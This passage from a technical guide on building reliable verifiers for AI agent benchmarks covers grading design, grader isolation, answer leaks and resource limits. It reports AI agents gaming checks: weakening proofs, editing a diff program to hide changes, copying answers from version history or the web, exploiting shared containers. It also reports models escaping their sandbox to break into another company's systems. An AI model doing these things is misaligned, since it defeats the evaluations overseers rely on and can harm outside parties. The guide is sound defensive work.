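| Machine at the login screen | Screenshot, 85% match | Whether small details of the screen are right |
| Administrator account tb-admin | Account picture | Whether the account has administrator rights |
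| Direct remote access | The screenshot arrives this way | Nothing |
| Remote access by web page | None of the three | Whether the page works |

The last row needs either a check or a shorter instruction. Bercovich had asked for the remote access partly to watch the installation. The third row might also produce a false fail, because an agent that created the account by hand, without set-up scripts, would have followed the instruction but might leave no picture for the verifier to find.

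### Making the instruction and the checks agree

A verifier has to accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one. Bercovich addresses the first condition, wanting instructions complete enough that meeting them implies passing the tests. The Terminal-Bench maintainers require both conditions, and their call for new tasks asks for verification that passes a solution "if and only if it correctly completes the task".

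A passing reference solution is not enough to show that the instruction and the test agree. *SETA* (2026) describes a task, written by an AI agent, that called for a script to archive a folder of projects and produce a report. The instruction described the report in ordinary language, but the test required four exact names or values that the instruction never mentioned. GPT-5.4 tried the task five times, made other choices for those four fields each time, and always failed the same two tests. The reference solution passed because the same agent had written both it and the test. The task-writing agent consistently missed such gaps when asked to review its own instruction, because it took its own conventions to be obvious.

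Human authors probably have the same blind spot. A good remedy is to give only the instruction to somebody who hasn't seen the tests or the solution, and ask what they would hand in. Each point where their answer would fail is a gap between the instruction and the tests. The author should add the missing detail to the instruction if it matters, for instance because another program will read the report, and otherwise loosen the check. Adding every detail is rarely the right fix. Bercovich sees each extra word as another chance to introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't cover.

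Some requirements are in neither the instruction nor the tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that must get the customer's confirmation before making a refund and report to them afterwards. Those duties come from the company's policy, not the customer's request. Any document the agent has to follow is part of the instruction, so the comparison should cover it too.

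### Six kinds of verifier

A verifier can check a result in several ways, and each has a typical blind spot. Several examples in this table come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested the official verifiers of six benchmarks with submissions they knew to be right or wrong.

| Kind | Benchmark | What the verifier does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | DeepSWE (programming) | Runs the submitted code on tests the agent can't see | Anything no test covers. On 36 of 106 tasks, the reference solution kept full marks after losing one block of changes |
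| Final state | τ²-bench (customer service) | Compares the database with the one the reference solution produces | Inaction. On 24 of 146 tasks the right database is the unchanged one |
| Exact answer | BFCL (tool calls) | Compares the agent's calls with an answer key | Errors in the key. Yin and colleagues dropped five tasks for this reason |
| Proof checker | SeVerus | Checks that a proof is valid | Whether the agent proved the right statement |
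| Crash before but not after a patch | CyberGym | Runs the agent's input on the program with and without the developers' fix | Which flaw caused the crash, if the fix changed several things |
| Measurement or simulation | OWE-Bench | Flies an aircraft design through 34 simulated flights, for example | Conditions that the simulator leaves out |

Comparing the final state is often the best choice for office work and customer service, because the state is harder to fake than a conversation. In one τ²-bench task, the agent has to verify a bank customer's identity. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and removed only the step that recorded the verification. The customer still gave a date of birth and address in the conversation. A model-written verifier accepted this run because of the dialogue, while the official verifier rejected it because the database held no record. Zhang and colleagues'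 rule is to judge a requirement by the state when both the state and the agent's words bear on it.

The state on screen may also differ from the state on disk. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edited text can be visible in a window without having been saved, and that only reading the file shows whether it was. The paper calls evidence like the file's contents *attested* and the agent's own statements *asserted*. Asserted evidence may suggest where to look, but it can't establish that the agent met a requirement.

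A verifier that compares states should also check what ought to stay the same. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants that work with calendars, email and notes, and counts a task as done only if the agent has made the required changes and preserved the relevant existing data. Without the second condition, an agent could add the right meeting, delete the rest of the calendar and still pass.

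When the right action is to change nothing, the comparison needs a second check alongside it. On 23 of the 24 τ²-bench tasks in the table, no other check remained, so an agent that did nothing got full marks. The dummy agent in the older τ-bench benefited from the same weakness. Requiring something that an idle agent won't produce, such as a recorded refusal that gives the correct reason, fixes this.

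The crash test gives no credit for meaningless input that crashes both versions of the program, so the agent has to find a flaw that the developers' fix removed. It also fails an agent that discovers a new flaw, because the program still crashes after the fix. A designer who wants to reward new discoveries needs a different verifier.

### Why a proof checker needs a second check

A proof checker either finds a proof valid or doesn't, which makes it seem the safest kind of verifier, but it checks the proof only against the statement in the submitted file. An agent that can edit that file can weaken the statement, or mark a lemma as assumed and leave it unproved. The checker is therefore enough on its own only if the agent changed nothing but the proof.

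Silva and colleagues removed the need for that trust with a second program, which compares each SeVerus submission with the original project. The executable code must be identical byte for byte, and every stated condition on what a function requires and guarantees must be unchanged. Nothing the target depends on, including lemmas the agent added, may contain an unproved assumption. A level counts as solved only if the submission passes both programs.

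The second check was needed because 13% of GPT-6 Sol's attempts and 24% of GPT-6 Luna's contained shortcuts that Verus alone would have accepted. Most of these shortcuts were lemmas that the agent had assumed without proof, but Luna also changed definitions or conditions in several attempts. In one, it proved the first of two facts stated in a lemma and deleted the second. After the checker flagged this, Luna restored the lemma and proved both facts.

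The agents could run the second checker while they worked, and these percentages include those runs as well as the final grading, so they don't measure how often the agents tried to submit a false proof. Programmers often assume a lemma and prove it later, so some of the shortcuts may have been ordinary unfinished work. Of the flagged attempts, 67 of Sol's 72 and 101 of Luna's 138 ended in a genuine solution, and only three final submissions passed Verus but failed the second check. Letting agents run the checker therefore seems to have kept them working on the task, because nothing else would have forced them to replace the assumptions with proofs.

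Even two checks can't show that the original statement was worth proving. If a specification for a sorting function requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. People have to review the specification, just as they review tests.

### Judging outcomes and not methods

Checks on the agent's method can reject good work. Bercovich has seen tests that check whether Pandas, a data-analysis library, is installed, although the task never asked for it. In a case from Yin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier for a banking task. The verifier included a list of the tools an agent could use. The list left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, and the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions.

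Verifiers can also accept bad work. Zhang and colleagues found that an official verifier for a medical-statistics task searched the text of the agent's script for five patterns, and that it passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. A script can contain the right words without doing the right calculation, so the fix is to run it on data with a known answer.

Some tasks have both kinds of check. Bercovich describes a task about Linux file permissions in which one set of tests checked whether the right people could perform the right operations, and another inspected the permission settings directly. The first set tests what the task is for, while the second could reject a different arrangement of settings that works just as well.

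Terminal-Bench's rules make an exception for checks that prevent cheating. SeVerus's ban on editing the program is one such check, since an agent could otherwise simplify the code to make a proof easy. When a method is part of the job, as with the bank's identity check, the instruction should require it and the verifier should check for the record it leaves.

Judging outcomes also makes it easier to accept several valid solutions. If the task is to draw up a school timetable, the verifier should check that every class has a teacher and a room, and that nobody is in two places at once. Comparing the agent's timetable with the reference would reject almost every correct answer. Where only the form of the answer varies, the verifier can first convert it to a standard form, for example by sorting a table's rows when their order doesn't matter. Where a few different end states are acceptable,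 the author can list them all.

Benchmark designers can also ask for a program instead of an answer. Bercovich finds programs easier to verify because the verifier can run them on any number of inputs. In all these cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend making each check as loose as possible while still separating correct solutions from wrong ones. For instance, if a program should reject bad input, the verifier can test for the right type of error and ignore the wording of the message.

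### Setting tolerances

Correct numerical answers rarely agree to the last digit, so the verifier needs a tolerance. A common rule accepts an answer x when

|x − r| ≤ max(a, ε|r|)

where r is the reference value, ε is a relative tolerance and a is an absolute one. With ε at 1% and a at 0.01, a reference value of 200 allows anything from 198 to 202. If the reference value is 0, the relative tolerance shrinks to nothing, and the absolute one allows answers from −0.01 to 0.01.

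The tolerance has to be wide enough to accept correct solutions and narrow enough to reject the nearest wrong one. If sound methods give results between 199.2 and 200.9, and a common mistake gives 205, a 1% tolerance rejects the mistake but a 3% tolerance would let it pass. The task author can find both limits by solving the task in several correct ways and then making the likely mistakes on purpose. If the tolerance affects how an agent should work, the instruction should state it.

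Sometimes no tolerance works well. One of Bercovich's tasks was to train word2vec, a model that represents words as lists of numbers. In a good model, subtracting "woman" from "queen" and adding "man" gives a result close to "king". Over 25 runs, the position of "king" among the nearest words ranged from 1 to 40. A limit of 10 would have failed some of these runs, while a limit of 75 would have passed them all but might also let a poor model through. The 25 passes also don't prove that a limit of 75 rarely fails good models, because a verifier that wrongly failed 11% of them would still pass 25 in a row about one time in 20. Bercovich was never satisfied with the test. Averaging over many such word puzzles would probably reduce the variation.

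### What hidden cases catch

When a benchmark scores agents on the same examples it gave them, it rewards solutions that fit only those examples, like the weekday function that stored ten answers. To measure this effect in OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues used the same formula to score each submission on the cases the agent had received and on hidden cases. They called the difference between the two scores the *deployment gap*.

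Over the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, scores were 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. Software had the most drastic failures. Of 896 attempts, 134 (about one in seven) passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. In one task, agents had to speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the part of MicroPython that runs all programs, so the gains didn't carry over to other programs.

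The models' ranking changed much less than their scores, with one exception. Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, about twice the typical gap, and using the provided cases for the ranking would have lifted it from eighth place to fifth. In a task to rebuild machine parts from drawings, its best attempt reproduced an example flange and bracket perfectly but scored 0.14 on a hidden flange and zero on a hidden bracket.

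Two tasks account for part of the gap because they deliberately used hidden data from a different setting, such as machines the agent had no data on. Without them, the average gap falls to 12 points. Little of the gap came from deliberate cheating, since Cole and colleagues found attempted exploits in only 1.3% of trials. Most of the agents apparently believed their solutions worked, and on average they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. Hidden cases are therefore worth having even if agents never cheat.

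A good hidden set includes more cases of the same kind as the examples, to catch stored answers. It also includes cases that the instruction implies but the examples leave out, such as an empty file or a leap year, to catch solutions that are too narrow. The second kind needs care because a hidden case can impose a requirement that nobody stated. Cole and colleagues limited theirs to what an engineer would expect from the task description. Each hidden case should be compared with the instruction, just like any other check.

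### Why verdicts vary

A verifier can be free of mistakes and still give different verdicts on the same work, because the conditions around it change. Five causes account for most of the trouble:

| Cause | How it changes the verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | A booking for "next month" is valid in one year and in the past the next | Set a fixed date in the environment and the verifier |
| Network | A website changes or goes down | Score offline, using saved copies. OWE-Bench's agents searched a snapshot of the web from 1 October 2026 |
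| Random seeds | The same program draws different random numbers and gives a different result | Fix the seed, or score over several seeds |
| Package versions | A new release of a library formats its output differently | Record the exact versions and keep the built container |
| Machine resources | A program meets a time limit on a fast machine and misses it on a slow one | Specify the hardware, or count the processor instructions, as OWE-Bench does for MicroPython |

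These differences can make a task impossible to pass. When Zhang and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 on their own systems, the reference solutions failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks, and the tests gave no verdict on ten more. They attribute this to their set-up and not to faults in the tests, but an agent tested there might have failed those tasks however good its work was.

Before accepting a task, Liang and colleagues have a checking agent build the environment twice from a clean state and compare snapshots of the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email. If the snapshots differ, agents in different trials would face different tasks. But two builds on the same afternoon share a date, a machine and the same package versions, so this test can miss three of the five causes. Doing the second build on another machine, with the clock set a year ahead, would make the test much stronger.

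The verifier needs a similar test, with the designer scoring one saved submission repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues ran each verifier three times where they could, and excluded two SWE-bench Verified tasks whose verdicts changed. Three runs reliably catch only the most inconsistent verifiers. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, all three runs will agree about 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). With 30 runs, the chance of missing the problem drops to about 4%, and scoring a saved submission usually costs far less than running an agent.

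### When a model may be the judge

Some results are hard for an ordinary program to assess, such as whether a summary is faithful to a long report. One alternative is to have a language model judge them. According to Bercovich, Terminal-Bench allows this only in rare and extraordinary circumstances, and the task's author must first show that the judge essentially never makes a mistake. One accepted way is to show that several different models always reach the same verdict. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models can make the same mistake.

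Cole and colleagues ruled out model judges for OWE-Bench. They cite research showing that such judges can favour their own outputs, miss errors in code and be swayed by text inserted into the work they are grading. The last problem matters most for a benchmark that has to resist gaming, because the agent writes the text the judge reads.

Model judges also make plain errors. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses one model judge for all its tasks, and Zhang and colleagues tested that judge on 500 of them. When it scored identical input twice at temperature zero, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. On 47 tasks, it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer. Its instructions allowed numbers to be off by up to 5%, yet on 100 tasks it failed numbers that were 4% off, and on 40 it passed numbers that were 6% off. A single line of code would have judged all of these numbers correctly. Even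 when a task needs a model judge, code should handle every check that it can.

On computer tasks, Sun and colleagues found that a simple judge, a model that reads the record of a run, accepted between 15% and 28% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Their system, VeriCUA, can also inspect files and databases, and it abstains when the evidence is insufficient. On tasks with Android phones, it wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for the simple judge. It gave a verdict in 82% of cases and was right in 95% of those. An error rate of 7.7% is still too high for a benchmark, but abstaining is worth copying because a person can then decide the unclear cases.

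Before a model's verdicts count, the designer should test it on varied submissions that people have already graded correctly. The model should give the same verdict each time it judges the same submission, accept correct answers in unfamiliar wording, reject answers that are nearly right, and ignore any claims or appeals in the submission. If it makes no mistakes on 300 such submissions, its error rate on similar work is probably below 1%. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because real agents may submit stranger work than the test includes.

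Liang and colleagues use a model judge only as a fallback for when the verifier program crashes, times out or can't read part of the final state. None of the tasks they accepted needed it during validation. But an agent whose work makes the program crash would then be graded by a judge that may be easier to persuade. It is safer to rerun the program and, if that fails, leave the trial without a verdict.

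Models are more useful for writing verifiers, because people can read and correct the program before release. They are not yet reliable enough to write verifiers alone. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79–96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21–70% of correct ones. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that official verifiers tended to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions. A designer can therefore run a model-written verifier alongside the official one and examine every submission on which they disagree.

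## Keeping the agent away from the grader and the answers

A verifier can check the right things and still give a wrong verdict if the agent can alter the tests, the tools that run them or the file that holds the result. The central rule is that, of the things the agent can change, only the work being judged may affect its score. When an agent repairs the date library, its changes to the library should decide the score, and any changes it makes to the test files, the program that runs the tests or the test report should have no effect.

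The agent must also be unable to read the answers. This takes separate precautions, because even a perfectly protected verifier will pass a copied solution.

### From the agent's machine to a verdict

Suppose the agent has finished repairing the date library. Its container holds the repaired code and everything else the agent created or changed, but the designer wants the score to depend only on the repair.

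*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, safely shuts down the agent's environment before scoring its work. The harness saves the agent's files, halts its container and shuts down the environment it worked in, and only then starts the environment that scores the files. Any program the agent left running in the background therefore stops before scoring begins.

Next, the harness copies only the files named in the output specification. For the date library, the list would include the library's source files but not its tests or the test runner's settings. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to draft the list automatically by running the reference solution in a throwaway container and checking which files it changes. The first draft is deliberately broad and typically includes the whole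 working folder, so it still has to be narrowed.

If the list of files to collect for grading is too broad, the agent's tampering can still affect the score. On one task, Zeng and colleagues scored the work in a fresh container but copied the whole working folder, so tests submitted by the agent could still replace the real ones. They prevented this by copying only the file that needed repair and adding their own tests. Correct solutions can fail when the list is too narrow. On an image-classification task, a shorter list worked for all 11 known solutions but left out a file that a new, honest solution needed. Designers can prevent most of these false fails by telling the agent which files they will collect.

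The files then go to a fresh, offline machine built from the designer's original image. In OWE-Bench, packages the agent installed while working don't carry over to this machine. This keeps out altered packages, but a solution that relies on a new package will fail, so the instruction should list the packages that will be available. The verifier's own tools should already be on the machine, because downloading them during scoring would make the verifier depend on the download source.

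The harness adds the checking code last, from a copy that no agent has touched, so it overwrites any submitted file of the same name. Cole and colleagues report that a model called Inkling edited a program that collects changes so that it would hide edits outside the allowed files. The edit had no effect because the verifier used its own copy of the program. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score in OWE-Bench's 2,912 trials.

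Finally, the verifier runs the checks and reports the result in a fixed format, such as a list of test names, each marked "pass" or "fail". A missing or malformed entry counts as a fail. The standard SWE-bench harness instead determines the result from the log of the test run, which the submitted code can also write to (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026, *Who Grades the Agent?*).

### When the submission has to run

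These steps give the most protection when the verifier only has to read the submission, as with a table of figures or a drawing. A repaired library has to be run to check whether it works, and once it runs on the verifier's machine, it can interfere with the tests. This is one reason separation alone isn't enough. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, separation stopped most attackers who relied on published exploits, but hardly any who had read the verifier.

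An easy precaution is to run the submitted code under a user account that can't change the tests or write the result. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, has a new tool for this called the Rewardkit Worker. But the expected answers stay on the same machine as the submitted code, protected only by file permissions.

SplitBench, built by Houlamy and colleagues, keeps the answers out of the environment where the submitted code runs. For the earlier task of writing a function that gives the weekday of any date, a trusted grader holds the test dates and the correct weekdays. It sends "29 February 2000" to the environment, where a small program passes the date to the submitted function and sends back whatever the function returns. The grader then checks whether the reply is "Tuesday". Even if the submitted code takes over the whole environment, it can only send a reply, and it still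 has to work out the correct weekday to pass.

The grading code can therefore be public. Only the hidden test data and a random seed that the operator chooses for each run have to stay secret.

SplitBench also runs each test, or each group of related tests, in a fresh environment. Houlamy and colleagues found that a shared environment made one Terminal-Bench task exploitable. The task asks for one program that works in two programming languages, and the original verifier tested both versions in the same environment. The first version could alter the second before its test, so a program that worked in only one language could pass.

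The grader still has to read the replies, so it should limit their size and accept only the expected type. Houlamy and colleagues got this wrong in one task, where their grader allocated memory according to a number the submission reported. A large enough number could have crashed the machine.

Existing benchmarks can adopt this design fairly cheaply. Coding agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the programming benchmark DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench's verdicts matched those of the original verifiers on 98.7% of ordinary attempts. Houlamy and colleagues then had agents read all the grading code, but not the answers, and attack the converted tasks. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the others succeeded because the original tests were weak, and none succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself.

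Of 429 attacks written during the conversion, the original verifiers accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none, but a converted task had to reject these attacks before it counted as finished. The 75% is therefore a better guide to how the design performs against new attacks.

### Eight design flaws and their repairs

Wang and colleagues drew eight classes of design flaw from past incidents, including several that a separate machine doesn't fix. These come from trusting something the agent can influence, or trusting the agent not to use something within its reach.

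| Class of flaw | Misplaced trust | Affected benchmark | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent will leave the verifier's surroundings alone | SkillsBench ran the agent and the verifier in one container | Score in a fresh container |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent will not look for the answers | NetArena published 5,000 questions with their answers | Keep answers out of reach and write private questions |
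| Running untrusted input as code | An answer is only text | AgentBench's database tasks could execute part of an answer as a program | Read answers as data in a strict format |
| Instructions to a model judge | The judge will treat the agent's text only as work to assess | WebArena put the answer straight into the judge's instructions | Mark off the answer, fix the format of the verdict and use code where possible |
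| Weak text matching | An answer that contains the right words is right | WebArena ignored whatever else a short answer contained | Require an exact or nearly exact match |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | No recorded failure means success | MLE-bench did not treat a crash during scoring as a failure | Fail by default |
| Trusting untrusted output | A result file must come from the verifier | FrontierSWE read scores from a folder the agent could write to | Compute the result where the agent has no access |
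| Excessive permissions | The agent will use only the access it needs | AgentBench gave a database container control over the host's container software | Remove access the task doesn't need |

Flaws often matter more in combination. Internet access does no harm if nothing useful is online, but it lets the agent look up the answers if they are on a public page. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but they can allow an agent that exploits a small weakness in one task to take control of the machine that scores all of them.

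Wang and colleagues turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions covering isolation, input handling, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and attacks before release. In probably the most useful item, reviewers go through every input the scoring program reads and ask, "What if the agent controlled this?" This can uncover flaws nobody has classified, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their eight classes may not cover new kinds of benchmark.

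### Which patches held

BenchJack, an automated auditor, found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, the exploit passed a third of the tasks.

Counting a benchmark's flaws is a poor way to judge how easy it is to game. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, so a single shared container can expose more tasks to gaming than dozens of loose checks. Shared environments and trust in untrusted output were the most common causes of successful exploits.

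Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it found new exploits for every one. A designer who had retested only the original exploits would have thought the benchmarks were fixed. The percentages below are calculated from the task counts that Wang and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the first exploit | Tasks passed after one round of patches | What the new exploit relied on |
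|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Loose matching of short answers |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Accepting that a task was impossible without asking why |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Checks that still ran in the agent's container |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Test output that submitted code could influence |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Submitted code running inside the evaluator |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Test output that submitted code could influence |
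| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | A shared container |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | A shared container |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Answers available in public data |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | A shared container |

In the study, patches tended to hold where the agent and the grader were already well separated. According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the data the grader reads came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. When the two shared an environment, the agent could alter or bypass the patches too.

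The patch for Terminal-Bench, for example, put secret codes around the test output so that the harness could tell where the genuine output began and ended. But the agent had full control of the container and could change the program that produced the output, so false results still arrived inside the codes. The patch for SWE-bench Verified rejected any file on a list of those known to alter the tests, but BenchJack altered them with a file that wasn't on the list. Both patches failed because the work was still scored in an environment that the submitted code could change.

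SWE-bench Pro did much better than SWE-bench Verified, although both test agents on repairing real software. Patches to the benchmark made the workspace read-only, sent output to a separate location, blocked network access and moved the program that interprets test results out of the container. The new exploit worked only on projects written in Python.

Wang and colleagues continued patching the four benchmarks in which one round of patches had cut the exploited share by more than half. After up to three rounds, the share was below 10% in all four and 0% in WebArena and OSWorld. This is encouraging, although the four had been chosen because they responded well to patching. The 0% results also cover only attacks by BenchJack, which ran on a coding agent available in May 2026, and a stronger attacker might find exploits it missed.

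MLE-bench shows the limits of separating the grader from the agent. Its patch moved the private answers out of the agent's container, so the agent could no longer read the answer files. But the hidden test items came from public datasets on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. An agent with internet access could still find the items and their answers there, and the exploited share stayed at 99%.

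### Where answers leak from

For coding benchmarks, one of the best-documented leaks is the project's version history. The public containers for SWE-bench Pro show the agent the project as it was before the repair, but later versions, including the repair, remain in the same container. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing these later versions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.7. The leak had therefore distorted comparisons between models as well as their scores, because it most helped the models whose exploration included the history. Agents could find the repair during ordinary exploration, without trying to cheat. When instructed to inspect the history, two Qwen models gained 17 and 21 points from the leak.

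Removing only the commits (saved sets of changes) that contain the answer is often not enough. *AuraForge* (2026), a method for training coding agents to write secure software, has agents rebuild features that were removed from a project. These features usually developed over many commits by different people, and agents kept exploiting the remaining history even after the commits with the reference code were hidden. AuraForge now supplies each project as a single commit without the earlier history. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which asks agents to find and fix all the bugs in a project, also withholds the history. If the answer exists only in later commits, as with most bug fixes, a designer could copy the earlier history into a new repository to preserve information that a programmer would normally have.

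Files built into the image can also contain the answers. Agents in the AuraForge study recovered the original code from installed copies of the same software package, including copies in the Python installation that their harness used. Searching only the project folder would have missed these copies, so the designer has to search the whole image, including the harness's files, for other copies of the project and for distinctive lines from the reference solution.

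Leaving answers out of the agent's container image is safer than hiding them in it. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests how software agents manage their memory across sessions, keeps its hidden checks and reference solutions outside the agent's container. It tested this barrier by planting a marked file outside the container and confirming that the agent couldn't read it. If the isolation isn't available, the trial records a failure instead of running without it. AppSci-Bench applies the same principle to data by keeping the records used in the final evaluation out of the agent's environment while the agent is working.

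Public web pages are harder to control. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to the software behind Open Library, an online book catalogue. The model found the finished feature in the project's public repository and copied the files. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write software documentation, removed identifying details from its tasks to prevent such searches. In an audit of an earlier version, agents still found the original change behind the task in 31% of runs.

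In a further 6% of DoGBench's runs, agents copied work left by other agents, because they all shared a host machine. Running each trial on a fresh machine prevents this, as long as agents can't leave anything for later trials in a shared folder or service.

Package servers can leak answers too. If the task is to repair version 2.1 of a library and the server offers version 2.2, which contains the repair, an agent can install the new version instead of fixing the old one. Houlamy and colleagues cite an analysis of evaluation logs that found agents doing this. The designer can install everything the task needs in advance, or run a private package server that holds only versions from before the repair.

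### How much of the internet to allow

Most coding tasks are best run without network access. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of programming game rules, compared five combinations of model and harness with and without internet access on tasks taken from public repositories. With access, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four solved more tasks than they did without it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites a similar finding from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. One leading model had retrieved most of its successful repairs instead of working them out, and its score fell substantially when it lost access to both the web and the version history. The paper also notes that cutting off the network alone doesn't stop such copying, which is to be expected if the answers are still in the container.

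The agent's container can be offline even when the model runs on a remote server, provided the harness runs outside the container and makes the model calls itself. DreamBench-SWE ran its agent inside the container and left the container connected so that the agent could call the model. It therefore doesn't claim to have isolated the network. DoGBench allows connections only to the model providers.

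Cutting off network access can make some tasks unfair, because a bug report may link to a screenshot or discussion that the agent needs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this loss on the grounds that the risk of leaked answers outweighs the value of the missing context. A designer can often avoid this trade-off by saving the linked pages, checking that they don't contain the answer and putting them in the environment.

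The same paper describes a weaker way to prevent copying when the harness can't fully disable the tools for it. After each run, a search of the record fails any otherwise successful run that used either of two commands for reading the version history. This check misses other ways of copying and also fails agents that used one of the commands innocently, so it works better as a second check on a sealed environment than as a replacement for one.

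An allowlist permits connections only to a few named addresses. It suits tasks that require installing software or calling a particular online service. But it doesn't control what the agent does at those addresses, and an approved site may host the answer alongside the material the agent needs. Houlamy and colleagues judged that none of the eight set-ups they compared, including their own, fully prevents misuse of permitted access. Designers should therefore keep the list short, grant read-only access where possible, and check what the agent could get from each service.

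A dated snapshot of the web is better for tasks that involve research. OWE-Bench's agents can search and read the saved pages, but can't download packages, code, data or models. A snapshot also lets everyone who runs the benchmark use the same pages. Cole and colleagues require any snapshot to predate the release of the tasks. If a task is built from an existing repair, the snapshot also has to predate the repair's publication, which put the answer online.

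Web search made almost no difference to OWE-Bench's scores. Five models attempted every task with and without it, and search changed their average reward by 0.003, where the maximum is usually 1. Few agents used it unprompted, so Cole and colleagues told two models to research earlier work before writing any code. The models did so in 79 of 80 trials, but scored no better than they did with the same instruction and no web access. The agents usually knew the relevant methods already, and the hard part was adapting them.

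The tasks explain why this result differs from GameLogicBench's, where opening the network raised scores. GameLogicBench's answers were online, whereas Cole and colleagues accepted only tasks that still needed substantial engineering after an agent had adapted public work. Designers can run the same comparison on their own tasks. If opening the network raises scores sharply, they should read the successful runs to see whether the agents found useful background or the answer itself.

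### Full or restricted permissions

Many realistic tasks require administrator rights. An agent can't install Windows on a virtual machine, repair a system service or reorganise file permissions without broad control of its environment. Restrictions also cause failures unrelated to ability, such as when an agent knows which diagnostic tool it needs but can't install it. But an administrator can alter almost anything in a container, including a verifier that runs there later, so there is also a case for restricting the agent.

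In their checklist, Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the capabilities that the task requires, and no administrator rights by default. This is essential when the agent and the verifier share a container, because only file permissions then separate them, and an administrator can override those permissions. It matters much less when scoring runs on a fresh machine that receives only the files listed in the output specification, because any other changes the agent makes stay in its own container. For command-line and system administration tasks, it is therefore usually better to give the agent full rights in a disposable environment, provided that scoring is separate.

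Those rights should end at the edge of the environment. The agent shouldn't be able to control the software that creates containers, write to the host's folders or use passwords that work elsewhere. Containers also share the host's kernel, so a badly configured one may let an agent escape, and Houlamy and colleagues note that current models can exploit such mistakes. A virtual machine for each trial is a stronger barrier, though it usually costs more to run. It is worth the cost for capable models, and especially for security tasks that ask an agent to break into systems.

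A weak barrier can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the benchmark. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on security tasks left their environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Designers should test the barrier as carefully as they test the verifier, and should stop a run as soon as an agent gets out of its environment.

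## Setting limits on turns, time, tokens and money

Most trials end when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit the designer set. Limits keep costs predictable and give every agent the same allowance. They also end hopeless trials, which tend to be the most expensive. Silva and colleagues allowed $5 per attempt on SeVerus, and GPT-6 Sol spent the full $5 on 88 of its 107 failed attempts.

Limits also make a benchmark harder to game. An agent with unlimited time can keep searching for weaknesses in the verifier, and one with unlimited graded submissions can keep guessing. But a limit that is too tight measures speed more than ability. It may also encourage cheating by making tasks harder, since most of the models Roth and colleagues tested hacked more as the puzzles got harder.

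### Choosing a unit

A designer can limit turns, actions, hours, tokens or dollars. A *turn* is one reply from the model, after which the harness carries out any commands in it. An *action* is a step that changes the environment, such as a move in a game. *Tokens* are short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and model providers usually charge by the token.

| Limit on | Favours | Hides |
|---|---|---|
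| Turns | Agents that put many commands in one reply | How long the model thinks and the commands run |
| Actions | Agents that plan before they act | Computation that leaves the environment unchanged |
| Hours | Fast models, and agents that keep working while commands run | Money spent, and delays at the model's provider |
| Tokens | Models that do a lot with each token, even expensive ones | The price of a token, and time spent waiting for commands |
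| Dollars | Models with low prices | The amount of work done, and later price changes |

Whether models are compared by tokens or by money can change which one looks best. On OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt and cost $105, while GPT-6 Astra used 89 million and cost $235. Cole and colleagues found that Astra scored highest at every token count its runs reached, and that Fable overtook it only by using more tokens. When they compared models by cost, GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt, and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest below that range.

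Models can get different amounts of work done in the same hour. In OWE-Bench runs with shortened time limits, the typical GPT run spent 93–99% of its time on calls to the model. The typical Claude run spent 32–73%, because it spent much more time waiting for commands to finish.

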